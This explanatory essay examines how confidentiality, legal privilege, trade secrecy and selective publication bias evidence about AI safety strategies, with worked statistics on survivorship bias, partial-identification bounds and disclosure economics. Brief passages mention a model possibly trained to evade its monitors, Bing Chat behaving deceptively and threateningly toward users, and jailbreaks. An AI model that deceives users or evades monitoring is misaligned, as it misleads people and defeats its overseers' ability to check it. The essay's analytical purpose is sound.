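# How disclosure limits bias the public record used to judge AI safety strategies

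## What is the public record, and what keeps evidence out of it?

An AI safety strategy is a plan for keeping advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Charitable funders pursue such strategies by paying for research, company boards by overruling or replacing executives, and AI developers by promising to test a model before releasing it. Outsiders judging whether a strategy worked must rely on its public record, which is everything that someone without special access can read or hear about the strategy and its results, including grant databases, press statements, test reports, court filings, interviews with former staff and leaks. Much relevant evidence never enters the public record because of disclosure limits, which are any rules, risks or incentives that keep evidence out. These limits affect every retrospective evaluation, meaning a judgement made after the fact about whether a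 grant, decision or commitment worked or was wise given what was known.

### Did it work, and was it wise?

How a choice turned out doesn't settle whether it was reasonable given the information the decision-maker had. For example, a funder may back a promising long shot that produces nothing, or a company may skip a safety test and, by luck, release a harmless model.

Suppose a foundation has paid a university group to study how language models deceive their users. To assess the grant's results, an evaluator needs to know what the group produced, who used it and, hardest of all, what would have happened without the money. The evaluator needs different evidence to judge whether the foundation chose sensibly: the application, the reviewers' comments and the competing proposals that the foundation turned down.

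With a board action, there can be an even wider gap between what outsiders know about the consequences and what they know about the reasons. When OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, the consequences were public within days, but the directors' reasons rested on conversations and documents that outsiders saw only later and in part. A company's safety commitment is usually a safety framework, a published policy on which AI risks the company will test for and what it will do at given levels of risk. Whether the company kept its commitment depends on which tests it ran and how it acted on the results. Whether it was sensible to make the commitment, or later to weaken it, depends on internal risk estimates, costs, and what managers believed their competitors were doing.

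Evidence about a decision's outcomes tends to build up after the decision is made, and many people hold it. The evidence about the reasons for the decision is mostly in one organisation's files and a few people's memories, where a single contract or a lawyer's instruction can keep nearly all of it private. Outsiders are tempted to judge whether the decision was wise by its results.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) makes the same distinction. It bars large AI developers from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with their own safety frameworks, but exempts statements made in good faith and "reasonable under the circumstances." California's Attorney General, who enforces the act, can go to court for the files that would show what a company knew when it made a statement, but a reader of the company's website cannot.

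### The main disclosure limits

Confidentiality contracts bind outside testers, board members, grantees and staff. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the resulting post. METR reported that the review changed none of its conclusions, but warned that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. The justification for such contracts is that they make developers more willing to share information. OpenAI gave METR the model's raw written reasoning and an account of internal incidents, and a developer would presumably share less if it expected this material to be published. This justification is weaker for contracts that forbid departing employees to criticise the company.

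Legal privilege protects communications between lawyer and client from compelled disclosure. Courts accept the loss of some evidence because clients need to be able to tell a lawyer the truth to get sound advice. The scope of the protection is disputed. In the District of Columbia's lawsuit against Meta over harm to teenagers, Judge Yvonne Williams found that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to "remove," "block" or "limit" parts of their research to reduce the company's liability, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health*. Williams held that privilege did not cover the advice, because it fell under an exception for communications that further a crime or fraud. Meta disagreed and said that no findings "were deleted or destroyed," according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*. But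 in related litigation, a federal magistrate judge held that messages in which in-house lawyers urged changes to a slide deck were privileged, as the Daily Journal reported in *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026).

Critics also face litigation risk. According to Futurism, Tyler Johnston, founder of the advocacy group The Midas Project, told an interviewer that OpenAI had subpoenaed him and demanded the name of every former employee the group had spoken to and what was said. Former employees who hear of such a demand have another reason to keep quiet.

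Defamation law lets people sue over false statements that damage their reputation, but even a true statement can be ruinously expensive to defend in court. A grantmaker who suspects that a grantee inflated its results may therefore decline the next application and say nothing.

Trade secrecy has an economic justification because firms invest more in research when rivals cannot copy it at once. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 forum post that collects accounts of publication practice at AI companies, cites an April 2025 *Financial Times* report that Google DeepMind had put a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. The justification for secrecy is weaker when the secret concerns safety. The same post cites interviews in which staff in the self-driving car industry described knowledge drawn from crash data as a competitive edge, but the public clearly has an interest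 in every manufacturer learning from a crash.

Personal privacy covers medical, family and personnel matters. A funder's account of a stalled project may omit that the lead researcher fell ill. Few readers would object, but the omission makes the research idea look worse than it was.

The limit on disclosing information that could help attackers has the strongest public justification. If an evaluator publishes a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets a model past its safeguards, any reader can try it. The AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from a group of government AI institutes, recommends transparency by default but makes an exception for such material. It also advises evaluators to withhold many of their test questions, because published questions may end up in developers' training data, making later models' scores on that test much less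 meaningful.

The last possible reason for withholding evidence is reputation. The forum post quotes Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI, who recalled pushback there against publishing research that drew attention to existential risk. Leo Gao, who worked at OpenAI when the post appeared, said that most of the company's research on the subject does get published, but acknowledged that colleagues might feel more pressure than he did.

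Lawmakers have treated reputation differently from the other grounds for secrecy. *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009), which set rules for classifying US government information, allowed secrecy for weapons, intelligence sources and the vulnerabilities of systems, but forbade using it to "prevent embarrassment to a person, organization, or agency" or to conceal error. California's act lets developers redact documents before publication when they need to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but it does not list embarrassment as a reason. This limit is hard to enforce because a company that wants to hide something embarrassing can often find a trade secret in the same paragraph. The act partly addresses this problem by requiring developers to describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as the underlying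 concern allows, and to keep the full text for five years.

### Where evidence drops out

Disclosure limits act at different stages in the life of a piece of evidence, and the stage decides whether anyone can get it back.

Some evidence is missing because nobody runs the study. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that topics AI companies rate among the highest risks, such as the persuasiveness of models and misinformation, will remain underexplored unless researchers study AI systems in everyday use. METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol has this kind of gap, because its testers focused more on what the model could do than on whether it could be trusted. METR wrote that it was impossible to check in an ordinary evaluation before release whether training had merely taught the model to evade its monitors, because the check requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

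In other cases people learn something and take care not to write it down. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on more than sixty interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and regulators about what companies do after a computer break-in. It finds that law firms increasingly tell the investigators not to produce a final report, for fear that a court will order the company to hand it over. The investigators know what went wrong, but the company's own engineers may never get a full account, and insurers cannot work out which defences are effective. Nobody has done comparable interviews inside AI developers' safety teams, but the legal incentive is not specific to cybersecurity. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes standard legal advice warning companies that an engineer's email about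 a possible design fault may later implicate them.

A larger share of the evidence is probably written down but stays inside the company. Calvin French-Owen, who left OpenAI in 2025, wrote that most of the company's safety work goes unpublished. The forum post that quotes him suggests that most of this work stays unpublished for mundane reasons, since busy teams don't have the weeks it takes to turn an internal result into a paper. Sometimes the law requires disclosure to officials but not to the public. California requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but exempts those reports from its public records law.

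Evidence can also be altered before publication. After METR published its evaluation of GPT-5, an earlier OpenAI model, staff member Lucas Sato listed what it had redacted: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report to OpenAI. He wrote that none of the redactions affected the conclusions. Readers could weigh that claim because METR had disclosed that it had made redactions. They can't do the same for an unannounced edit, which they would have to detect by comparing versions. The magistrate judge who upheld Meta's privilege claim still ordered the company to produce further versions of the disputed slide deck.

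A withheld document can still become public through a subpoena, a leak or a later release. If nobody wrote anything down, an evaluator has to rely on witnesses, whose memories fade and who may have signed contracts that limit what they can say. If a study was never run, more access won't help because there is no result to find.

### Motive and pattern

*Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, by Ezell and Bucknall, draws on the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries to distinguish four company practices: influencing what research happens and how (generation), controlling who sees the results inside and outside the firm (visibility), shaping how far people trust them (perceived credibility), and avoiding recognition of a risk (acknowledgement). The studies that nobody runs fall under generation, most of the unreleased and altered documents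 fall under visibility, and a refusal to write findings down falls under both visibility and acknowledgement.

Perceived credibility is a useful addition to the points of loss, which do not cover it. A company can leave a damaging study public and still reduce its influence by funding critics of its method, so an evaluator who recovered every missing document would still face a distorted record. But a taxonomy of harmful practices leaves out losses that involve no misconduct, such as those caused by a researcher's illness or a lack of time to write a paper.

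Limiting confidentiality protections and expanding legal privileges, two of the seven kinds of reform that Ezell and Bucknall discuss, seem to conflict. Schwarcz and colleagues show why someone might want both. They would protect the working papers of a breach investigation whether or not a lawyer commissioned it, so that investigators could write freely again, but would also require disclosure of specific forensic evidence.

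Casper and colleagues are concerned that companies release evidence of benefits more readily than evidence of harm, a pattern they call selective disclosure. Their example is Bing Chat, an assistant Microsoft announced in February 2023 that some users found deceptive and even threatening. Microsoft patched the system but never published a report on what had gone wrong, which the researchers attribute to its public relations interests. If disclosure is selective in this way, they argue, a government that waits for strong published evidence before acting will systematically neglect some risks. They propose starting with rules that force companies to produce and document evidence.

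One case cannot establish a pattern, and Microsoft's motive is an inference. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 7,800 filings in which companies told US investors about events involving AI. About two-thirds of the filings were overwhelmingly positive. Selective disclosure could explain this, but so could a period of mostly good news, and we can't tell which from the filings alone.

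In its neutral sense, "selective disclosure" means releasing evidence at rates that depend on what the evidence shows, whether or not the motive is bad. The AAIMES Network, however, uses the term approvingly, to mean withholding dangerous details.

### The case for withholding

The fullest argument for keeping some safety evidence private comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* covers tests of whether an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon. The Forum has an interest in how much developers must disclose, but the problem it describes is real. A detailed report may contain hazardous information, and even a vague one can draw malicious readers' attention to a method or a weak model they would otherwise have overlooked. The Forum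 therefore proposes sharing an item more widely only where there is high confidence that doing so is safe.

| Tier | Who sees it | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Public disclosure | Anyone | Research question, general methods, models tested\*, example tasks\*, method of analysis\*, main findings\*, limitations |
| Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers | Full threat models\*, detailed methods, detailed analysis\*, techniques used to enhance the model\* |
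| Private disclosure | The developer and, where appropriate, government agencies | Specific vulnerabilities\*, training data, private datasets |

The asterisks mark items whose tier may change with the result of the test. For instance, a report names the model by default, but the Forum advises against naming it if it turns out to have an exploitable weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. Some of the experts the Forum consulted want more openness whenever a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, so that outsiders can check the claim. When a model crosses a danger threshold, researchers may publish little beyond the overall level of risk.

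Each of these rules is sensible, but together they produce a public record with ample detail about models that passed and very little about models that failed. This selective disclosure is deliberate and has a good reason, but an evaluator who reads only the detailed reports will overestimate how often models pass, just as they would if companies were protecting their image. Two provisions reduce this bias. The overall risk level normally stays public, and details of a vulnerability may be shared more widely after the developer has fixed it or after a set period (the Forum gives twelve months as an example).

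A later brief, the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, adds that developers stop sharing information even with one another when they fear regulatory penalties, lawsuits or the loss of a competitive edge. In March 2025, the Forum's members signed an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities in confidence. The Forum reports that the first year's exchanges led to concrete safety improvements at member firms, but it doesn't name any of the improvements, so an outsider judging this strategy in retrospect would have no evidence to check the claim against.

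## How far can selective disclosure distort a success rate?

Disclosed evidence can mislead even when all of it is accurate. If disclosed results differ from undisclosed ones, anyone who judges the whole group by the disclosed results will get the wrong answer. Statisticians call this error survivorship bias. The usual example is from the Second World War, when Abraham Wald, a mathematician in the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, worked out how to estimate the vulnerability of aircraft from the damage to those that returned.

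In the popular version of the story, the military wanted to armour bombers where returning planes had the most bullet holes. Wald told them to armour the engines, which had few holes because planes with damaged engines had crashed. Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, found no record of this advice. Wald's memoranda are highly technical and make no recommendations about armour. However, Wald's colleague W. Allen Wallis later wrote that the military had been inclined to protect the parts with the most hits, and that Wald's methods started from the opposite inference.

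The memoranda, which the Center for Naval Analyses reprinted as *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (1980), include a hypothetical mission in which 359 of 400 planes return, 119 of them with hits. The engines make up 27% of the area exposed to enemy fire but took only 19% of the hits on the returning planes. The fuselage makes up 35% of the area and took 39% of the hits. If enemy fire lands evenly, the returning planes have relatively few engine hits because those hits tend to bring planes down.

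Wald first estimated q, the chance that a plane survives a hit anywhere. He assumed that enemy fire had downed all the lost planes and that each hit was equally dangerous, however many the plane had already taken. The 68 planes that returned with one hit are then a fraction q of all the planes hit exactly once, the 29 that returned with two hits are a fraction q² of those hit exactly twice, and so on. Dividing each count by its fraction and adding the results must give the 160 planes that enemy fire hit, so q is about 0.85. The returning planes had 72% as many engine hits as the engines' area would predict, so the chance of surviving an engine hit is 72% of 0.85, or 61%. An engine hit therefore has a 39% chance of bringing the plane down, compared with 5% for a hit on the fuselage.

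Wald could do this because he knew how many planes had taken off and had a physical reason to expect each part to be hit in proportion to its area. He could not have learned either from the bullet holes alone. When he dropped the assumption about where hits landed, he could find only a lower limit on the chance that a plane would survive a hit to a given part.

### Why the reason for a gap matters

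*Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976) sets out the conditions under which an analyst can safely ignore the process that removed the data. The main condition is that the data are missing at random, meaning that the chance of a value being missing doesn't depend on the value itself once the analyst has taken the observed data into account. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, an introduction to the subject, uses the example of a weighing scale that fails more often on soft surfaces. An analyst who knows which surface each object was on can allow for this. But if the scale fails more often for heavy objects, the weights are missing not at random. The recorded weights will then be too low on average, and the analyst can't tell from the records by how much.

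Suppose a funder publishes reports on most of its large grants and few of its small ones, whatever the results. If large grants succeed more often, the published success rate will be too high. An evaluator who knows the size of every grant can correct for this by calculating a success rate for each size and weighting each rate by the total number of grants of that size. The evaluator can't correct the rate this way if the funder's staff publish reports because the projects went well.

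Researchers often assume that data are missing at random because it gives them a single answer. The economist Charles Manski argues in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) that this assumption is rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment. It is especially hard to defend when an organisation chooses which reports about its own work to release.

### Calculating the apparent success rate

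Suppose funders support 100 AI safety projects and 40 of them succeed. Let p be the true success rate, here 0.4. Let s be the disclosure rate of successes, meaning the probability that a successful project's result becomes public, and let f be the disclosure rate of failures. A share ps of all projects succeed and become public, while a share (1 − p)f fail and become public. The apparent success rate, p′, is the share of public results that are successes:

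p′ = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

If 40 of 100 projects succeed, and the public sees 90% of the successes (s = 0.9) but only 30% of the failures (f = 0.3), it sees 36 successes and 18 failures. The success rate among these 54 visible projects is 67%, compared with 40% among all 100.

The effect is easier to see in odds, which are the number of successes for each failure:

p′ / (1 − p′) = [p / (1 − p)] × (s / f)

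The true odds are 40 to 60, or two successes for every three failures. Successes are three times as likely as failures to become public, so the apparent odds are three times as high, at two successes for every failure. The distortion depends only on the ratio of the two disclosure rates, so a fairly open field can have a more misleading public record than a secretive one that discloses successes and failures at the same rate.

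| Disclosure rate of successes (s) | Disclosure rate of failures (f) | Visible successes | Visible failures | Apparent success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 36 | 18 | 67% |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 12 | 6 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 20 | 30 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 12 | 54 | 18% |

The last row swaps the two original rates. This could easily happen in AI safety. A company that fixes a dangerous flaw may have good security reasons to say nothing, while journalists and former employees will pursue a failure that looks like a scandal. The same 40 successes can therefore look like a success rate of 67% or 18%.

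With a threefold ratio, the gap in percentage points between the apparent and true success rates is close to its largest when the true rate is around 40%. The same disclosure rates (0.9 for successes and 0.3 for failures) turn a true rate of 5% into an apparent rate of 14%, and a true rate of 95% into 98%.

Collecting more results disclosed in the same way doesn't correct the bias. With 10,000 projects instead of 100, the public would see about 5,400, and about 67% of them would still be successes. The usual 95% margin of error would shrink from about 13 percentage points to just over one, so the evaluator would become much more confident in a figure that is 27 points too high. Manski distinguishes between statistical imprecision, which disappears as a sample grows, and identification problems, which remain however large the sample is. Missing results cause an identification problem, which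 only better data can reduce.

### How much can an evaluator still know?

An evaluator who doesn't know s and f can't reverse the distortion but can work out how large it might be. Since 1989, Manski has developed a way of doing this that makes no assumption about why results are missing. The example has 36 visible successes, 18 visible failures and 46 unknowns. The true success rate is 36% if all 46 hidden projects failed and 82% if they all succeeded, so it must lie between these bounds. The gap between them, 46 percentage points, equals the share of results that are missing.

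This calculation requires the total number of projects. An evaluator who had found 54 projects but did not know how many others existed would have to allow for thousands of hidden failures or thousands of hidden successes, so the success rate could be anywhere from almost zero to almost 100%.

Bounds of 36% to 82% are wide, but they rule out a funder's claim that nine in ten projects succeeded and a critic's claim that three-quarters failed. A common objection is that bounds this wide are useless. The statistician William Cochran and two colleagues proposed a cautious treatment of missing survey responses in 1954, but he later judged that the possible errors it produced were too large to be useful. Manski thinks researchers should accept that they can't always draw conclusions as strong as they would like.

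Narrowing the range requires an assumption. If the evaluator is confident that successes were at least as likely as failures to become public, then hidden projects succeeded no more often than visible ones. At most two-thirds of the 46 hidden projects were therefore successes, and the upper bound falls from 82% to 67%. If the evaluator also believes that successes were at most three times as likely as failures to become public, the lower bound rises to 40%.

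| Assumption about disclosure | Lowest possible rate | Highest possible rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 82% |
| Successes at least as likely as failures to become public | 36% | 67% |
| Successes one to three times as likely | 40% | 67% |
| Successes two to three times as likely | 40% | 50% |
| Successes and failures equally likely (missing at random) | 67% | 67% |

*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a review of these methods, recommends reporting results in roughly this way, so that readers can see how much each assumption contributes. The last row gives the most precise answer, but in this example that answer is badly wrong. Stronger assumptions produce stronger but less believable conclusions, a trade-off Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. Manski's book *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (2003) explains that the visible results can't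 show which row to use, because they can't contradict an assumption about the hidden ones. To choose a row, the evaluator needs outside knowledge, such as how the funder decides what to publish.

Comparing groups can also narrow the range. Manski imagines three clinicians whose incomplete records put their patients' chances of survival at 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100%. If the true chance is the same for all three, it must lie within every range, which leaves 50–60%. An evaluator could compare several AI safety funders in this way, but would have to assume that they all back equally promising projects, which few funders would accept.

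It is often more useful to start from the verdict and ask what it depends on. Masten and Poirier (2017), in *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers*, look for the weakest assumptions that support a given conclusion, building on a 1995 paper by Joel Horowitz and Manski. Take the verdict that more than half of the 100 projects succeeded. With 36 visible successes, it holds if at least 15 of the 46 hidden projects also succeeded. In terms of disclosure, the verdict fails if successes were at least twice as likely as failures to become public. (In the example they were three times as likely, and only four of the hidden projects succeeded.)

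*Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* (2024) calls this kind of exercise a "tipping-point" analysis and suggests it for cases where researchers can't assign a value to an unknown quantity but have a sense of which values would be implausible. Grant evaluators are often in this position. They may have no idea what fraction of failures a funder publishes but be fairly sure that it publishes successes at more than twice that rate.

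When two assumptions are in doubt, the tipping points form a curve, which Masten and Poirier call a breakdown frontier. Suppose some of the 36 visible successes were exaggerated and were really failures. For the verdict to hold, each one must be offset by one more success among the 46 hidden projects. With six such failures, at least 21 hidden projects must have succeeded, instead of 15.

### Antidepressant trials

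Medicine has some of the best measurements of disclosure rates, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) holds trial results that were never published in journals. A company seeking drug approval must report all of its mid-stage and late-stage trials to the agency. The FDA also receives the plan for each trial before it starts, which stops companies from hiding a trial or changing the definition of success afterwards.

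Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants, covering 74 trials and 12,564 patients, with the published literature. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and all but one appeared in journals, according to *Effectiveness of antidepressants*, a later review. Of the 36 negative or questionable trials, 22 were never published. Another 11 were published with a result that looked positive, because the articles left out the main outcome measure from the original plan or used one chosen after the fact, as the German drug bulletin Der Arzneimittelbrief reported. Journals presented the other three accurately.

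The true success rate was therefore 51%, but 48 of the 51 trials published in journals, or 94%, appeared positive. By the apparent-rate formula, selective publication accounts for about half of the difference. Journals published 97% of the positive trials and 39% of the others, so positive trials were 2.5 times as likely to appear. If every article had been accurate, this would have raised the apparent success rate from 51% to 73%. The 11 misleading articles account for the remaining 21 points.

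Misleading articles can also make the bounds wrong, because the bounds are calculated as if every visible result were accurate. A reader who knew that there were 74 trials, 48 of them apparent successes, and assumed nothing about the 23 missing ones would have put the true rate between 65% and 96%, a range that excludes the correct answer.

The distortion was smaller for estimates of how well the drugs worked. These estimates are effect sizes, which here measure how much more patients improved on the drug than on a placebo, in standard deviations. The average was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's files, so the published benefit was overstated by about a third, but the drugs still beat a placebo in the FDA's data. The error varied widely between drugs. Switching from published data to FDA data lowered the effect size by 10% for fluoxetine (Prozac) and by 41% for nefazodone, according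 to *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*. All of fluoxetine's trials had been published, so the entire 10% drop came from how the articles reported their results.

In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2022), Turner, Cipriani and colleagues repeated the comparison for four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA's files contained 30 trials with 13,747 patients, and the agency had judged 15 of the trials positive. Journals reported all 15 accurately, but only seven of the other 15. Six of the remaining eight were never published. The other two appeared only in a joint article, which obtained a positive result by departing from the original plan for handling patients who dropped out.

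Even so, reporting was better for the newer drugs. Journals had accurately reported 47% of their negative trials, by the follow-up's count, compared with only 11% for the older drugs. The overstatement of the average effect fell from 0.10 to 0.05. In between, medical journals had begun to require companies to register trials in advance, and a 2007 US law had made it compulsory to register trials and report their results. Turner and colleagues think these changes probably played a major role, but acknowledge that lawsuits and bad publicity might have had much the same effect without them.

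The evidence for improvement is fairly thin, since five of the six unpublished trials tested the same drug, vilazodone. The estimate of the remaining bias is also fragile, because the overstatement disappeared when the researchers counted only the doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved.

### Private tests on a public leaderboard

A company can also distort the public record by testing several versions of a product and publishing only the best score. On the website Chatbot Arena, users compare anonymous answers from two AI models and vote for the better one, and the site ranks the models by these votes. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site let a few companies test many versions in private and choose which score to make public. Meta tested 27 private versions on the main leaderboard shortly before it released its Llama 4 models in 2025.

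Choosing the best score inflates the result even when all the versions are equally good, because every score includes some luck. If ten equally good versions have scores that follow a bell curve around the same true value, each score has a 93.3% chance of falling below a point 1.5 standard deviations above that value. The chance that all ten fall below that point is 0.933 to the tenth power, or about one-half. The best of ten therefore has about an even chance of beating the true value by at least 1.5 standard deviations. On average, the best score exceeds the true value by slightly more than 1.5 standard deviations with ten versions and by about two with 27.

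Singh and colleagues tested this by entering two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. The identical copies' scores had margins of error of about ±20 points. If these are ordinary 95% margins, the standard deviation is about 11 points, and a company that entered ten identical copies and reported only the highest score could expect to gain about 17 points by luck alone.

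Companies that test versions of differing quality will usually gain more than this, but some of the gain is legitimate, because a company that picks a better model and releases it has improved its product. The leaderboard misleads users if the company releases something else, and Singh and colleagues point out that the Arena didn't guarantee that the ranked version was the public one. Their simulations don't settle how much companies gain in practice, since the paper gives gains of about 100 points from testing ten versions and about 50 points from testing 20, which are hard to reconcile.

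The researchers also never saw the scores of Meta's private versions. They recovered the number of hidden results but couldn't make the direct comparison that the FDA's files allow. The paper discloses that several of them work for Cohere, a competitor with models on the same leaderboard. The argument about luck doesn't depend on whom they work for, and it also applies to a company that runs a safety test on several versions of a model, or scores the test in several ways, and reports the most reassuring result.

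### From drug trials to AI safety strategies

The formula and the bounds work for any set of results that an evaluator can sort into successes and failures, but an evaluator can't use the disclosure rates from medicine. In the antidepressant studies, the distortion varied fourfold between drugs, even though the drug companies had similar products, the same regulator and the same financial reason to publish favorable results.

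AI safety strategies differ from one another much more than antidepressants do. If a company's internal safety test goes badly, outsiders may never hear of it. When OpenAI's board tried to remove Sam Altman and failed, the failure was public within days. The disclosure rate for failures can therefore be low for one kind of strategy and very high for another. A success rate that combined the two kinds could be too high or too low, and the evaluator could not tell which.

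Evaluators of AI safety also lack two things that made the other studies possible. Wald knew how many planes had taken off, and Turner's teams had a full list of trials, but nobody keeps a complete list of AI safety strategies, although some funders publish grant databases that provide a total for part of the field. The FDA also held each trial to a definition of success that the company had set in advance, whereas people who have read the same documents can disagree about whether a safety framework prevented any harm. Exaggerated successes are therefore probably at least as serious a problem as hidden failures, and bounds do not account for them.

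Known outcomes set limits on a group's success rate, however small the group is. Suppose five companies make the same safety commitment. Two are known to have kept it, one is known to have broken it, and the other two have published nothing. Between 40% and 80% of the five kept the commitment, but that range is weak evidence of what a sixth company would do.

A success rate has no clear meaning for a strategy with no close equivalent, such as a board's decision to dismiss a chief executive. The evaluator can still look for a tipping point by asking what a hidden document would have to contain to reverse the verdict, and how likely it is that such a document would have stayed hidden.

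## What can be inferred from silence?

When a job applicant lists every exam grade except one, an employer will suspect that the missing grade is bad. Economists have worked out when this suspicion is justified. Philosophers have studied a related inference, that if nobody has reported an event, it didn't happen. People who evaluate AI safety strategies rely on both inferences, often without noticing.

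### The unravelling argument

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) describes a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and earns more when the buyer buys more. The salesman may conceal any of the data but can't lie about them. Milgrom proves that the salesman will reveal everything that matters to the buyer. The economist Sanford Grossman published essentially the same argument at about the same time.

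Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, explains what economists call unravelling, using students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only students above 3.8 reveal their averages, employers will assume that a silent student has about 2.9, the middle of the remaining range. Every student between 2.9 and 3.8 would then gain by revealing their average. Once they do, the silent students average 2.45, and everyone above that has a reason to reveal theirs. The process continues until only the students at the very bottom have nothing to gain.

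Milgrom gives a shorter proof. The salesman can always reveal everything, so he will conceal data only if buyers then think at least as well of the product as they would after seeing all of it. But if buyers draw correct conclusions, their opinions match the truth on average. Concealment therefore can't make them overrate some products without making them underrate others, and a salesman with an underrated product would reveal the data.

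If the argument applied to AI companies, evaluators would have little to worry about. Everyone would treat a withheld safety test result as the worst possible one, so nearly every company would publish. The argument depends on five premises about the readers and the party with the evidence, whom economists call the sender.

| Premise | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|
| Disclosure costs nothing | Senders stay silent if their results are only slightly better than readers assume |
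| Readers know what evidence the sender has | Senders with bad results can pass for senders with no results |
| Senders can't lie | Senders with bad results claim good ones, so readers learn little from speech or silence |
| All senders want readers to think as well of them as possible | Some senders with excellent results stay silent |
| Readers assume the worst about silence | Senders with bad results gain by staying silent |

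California's ban on misleading statements about safety frameworks gives some support to the third premise. The second is harder to satisfy because, as Milgrom points out, the buyer must be able to verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know."

Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time for only some of the data. If the findings are comparable, the salesman will report the best ones, and a sensible buyer will assume that each of the others is no better than the worst one reported. So if a developer runs 20 comparable safety tests and publishes five, readers should assume that the other 15 went no better than the worst of the five, but they can do this only if they know that 20 were run.

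### When disclosure is costly

Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that even a fixed cost of disclosure stops the unravelling. Suppose the quality of a company's safety work is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the company wants readers to rate it as highly as possible, and publishing the evidence costs c on the same scale. The company publishes only if its quality is above some threshold T, so readers rate silent companies at their average quality, T/2. A company exactly at the threshold does equally well by publishing, which gives it T − c, and by staying silent, which gives it T/2, so T = 2c.

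If publishing costs 0.1, companies below 0.2 stay silent and readers rate them at 0.1. A company at 0.15 is better than readers think, but publishing would cost it 0.1 and raise its rating by only 0.05. If publishing costs 0.5 or more, no company publishes and readers learn nothing from silence.

Silence is more suspicious when disclosure would have taken little effort. Writing a paper takes weeks, so the absence of one is weak evidence of a bad result. Confirming that a promised test took place takes one sentence, so a company that won't do it has less of an excuse.

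Smith notes that critics often fault Verrecchia's model for assuming that disclosure costs the same whatever the evidence shows. Good news can be the most expensive to release, because it may attract competitors. Smith cites a 1990 model by Alfred Wagenhofer in which, under some conditions, firms disclose only moderate results. For this reason, a company could keep secret a safety technique that also made its AI model more useful to customers.

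Organizations with excellent results may also feel little need to publicize them. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) cites a study which found that top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings and mid-ranked schools the most likely. Another study found that restaurants with the highest hygiene ratings didn't display them, while those with slightly lower ratings did, to distinguish themselves from worse ones. An evaluator who assumed the worst about every restaurant that didn't display its rating would have misjudged some of the cleanest.

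### When readers don't know whether there is any evidence

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would change the share price but not future earnings. Rivals can't exploit such information, so Verrecchia's cost doesn't explain the silence. Dye's explanation is that shareholders can't be sure the manager has the information, so a manager with bad news can keep quiet and look like one with no news.

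Suppose again that quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and let q be the probability that a company has evidence of its quality. Disclosure is free, but a company without evidence can't prove that it has none. Companies with evidence publish it if their quality is above a threshold T.

Two groups stay silent. Companies without evidence make up a share 1 − q of all companies and have an average quality of ½. Companies hiding bad evidence make up a share qT and have an average quality of T/2. Readers can't tell the groups apart, so they give every silent company the average for both:

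[(1 − q) × ½ + qT × T/2] / [(1 − q) + qT]

A company exactly at the threshold does equally well by publishing, which earns it a rating of T, and by staying silent. Setting the average equal to T and rearranging gives

qT² + 2(1 − q)T − (1 − q) = 0

and the positive solution is

T = √(1 − q) / (1 + √(1 − q))

| Chance that a company has evidence (q) | Threshold and rating of silent companies (T) | Share of all companies that stay silent | Share of silent companies that are hiding evidence |
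|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

As q approaches 1, the threshold falls to zero and the unravelling argument works again. But even when 99% of companies have evidence, the 9% of them with the least favourable evidence can still withhold it.

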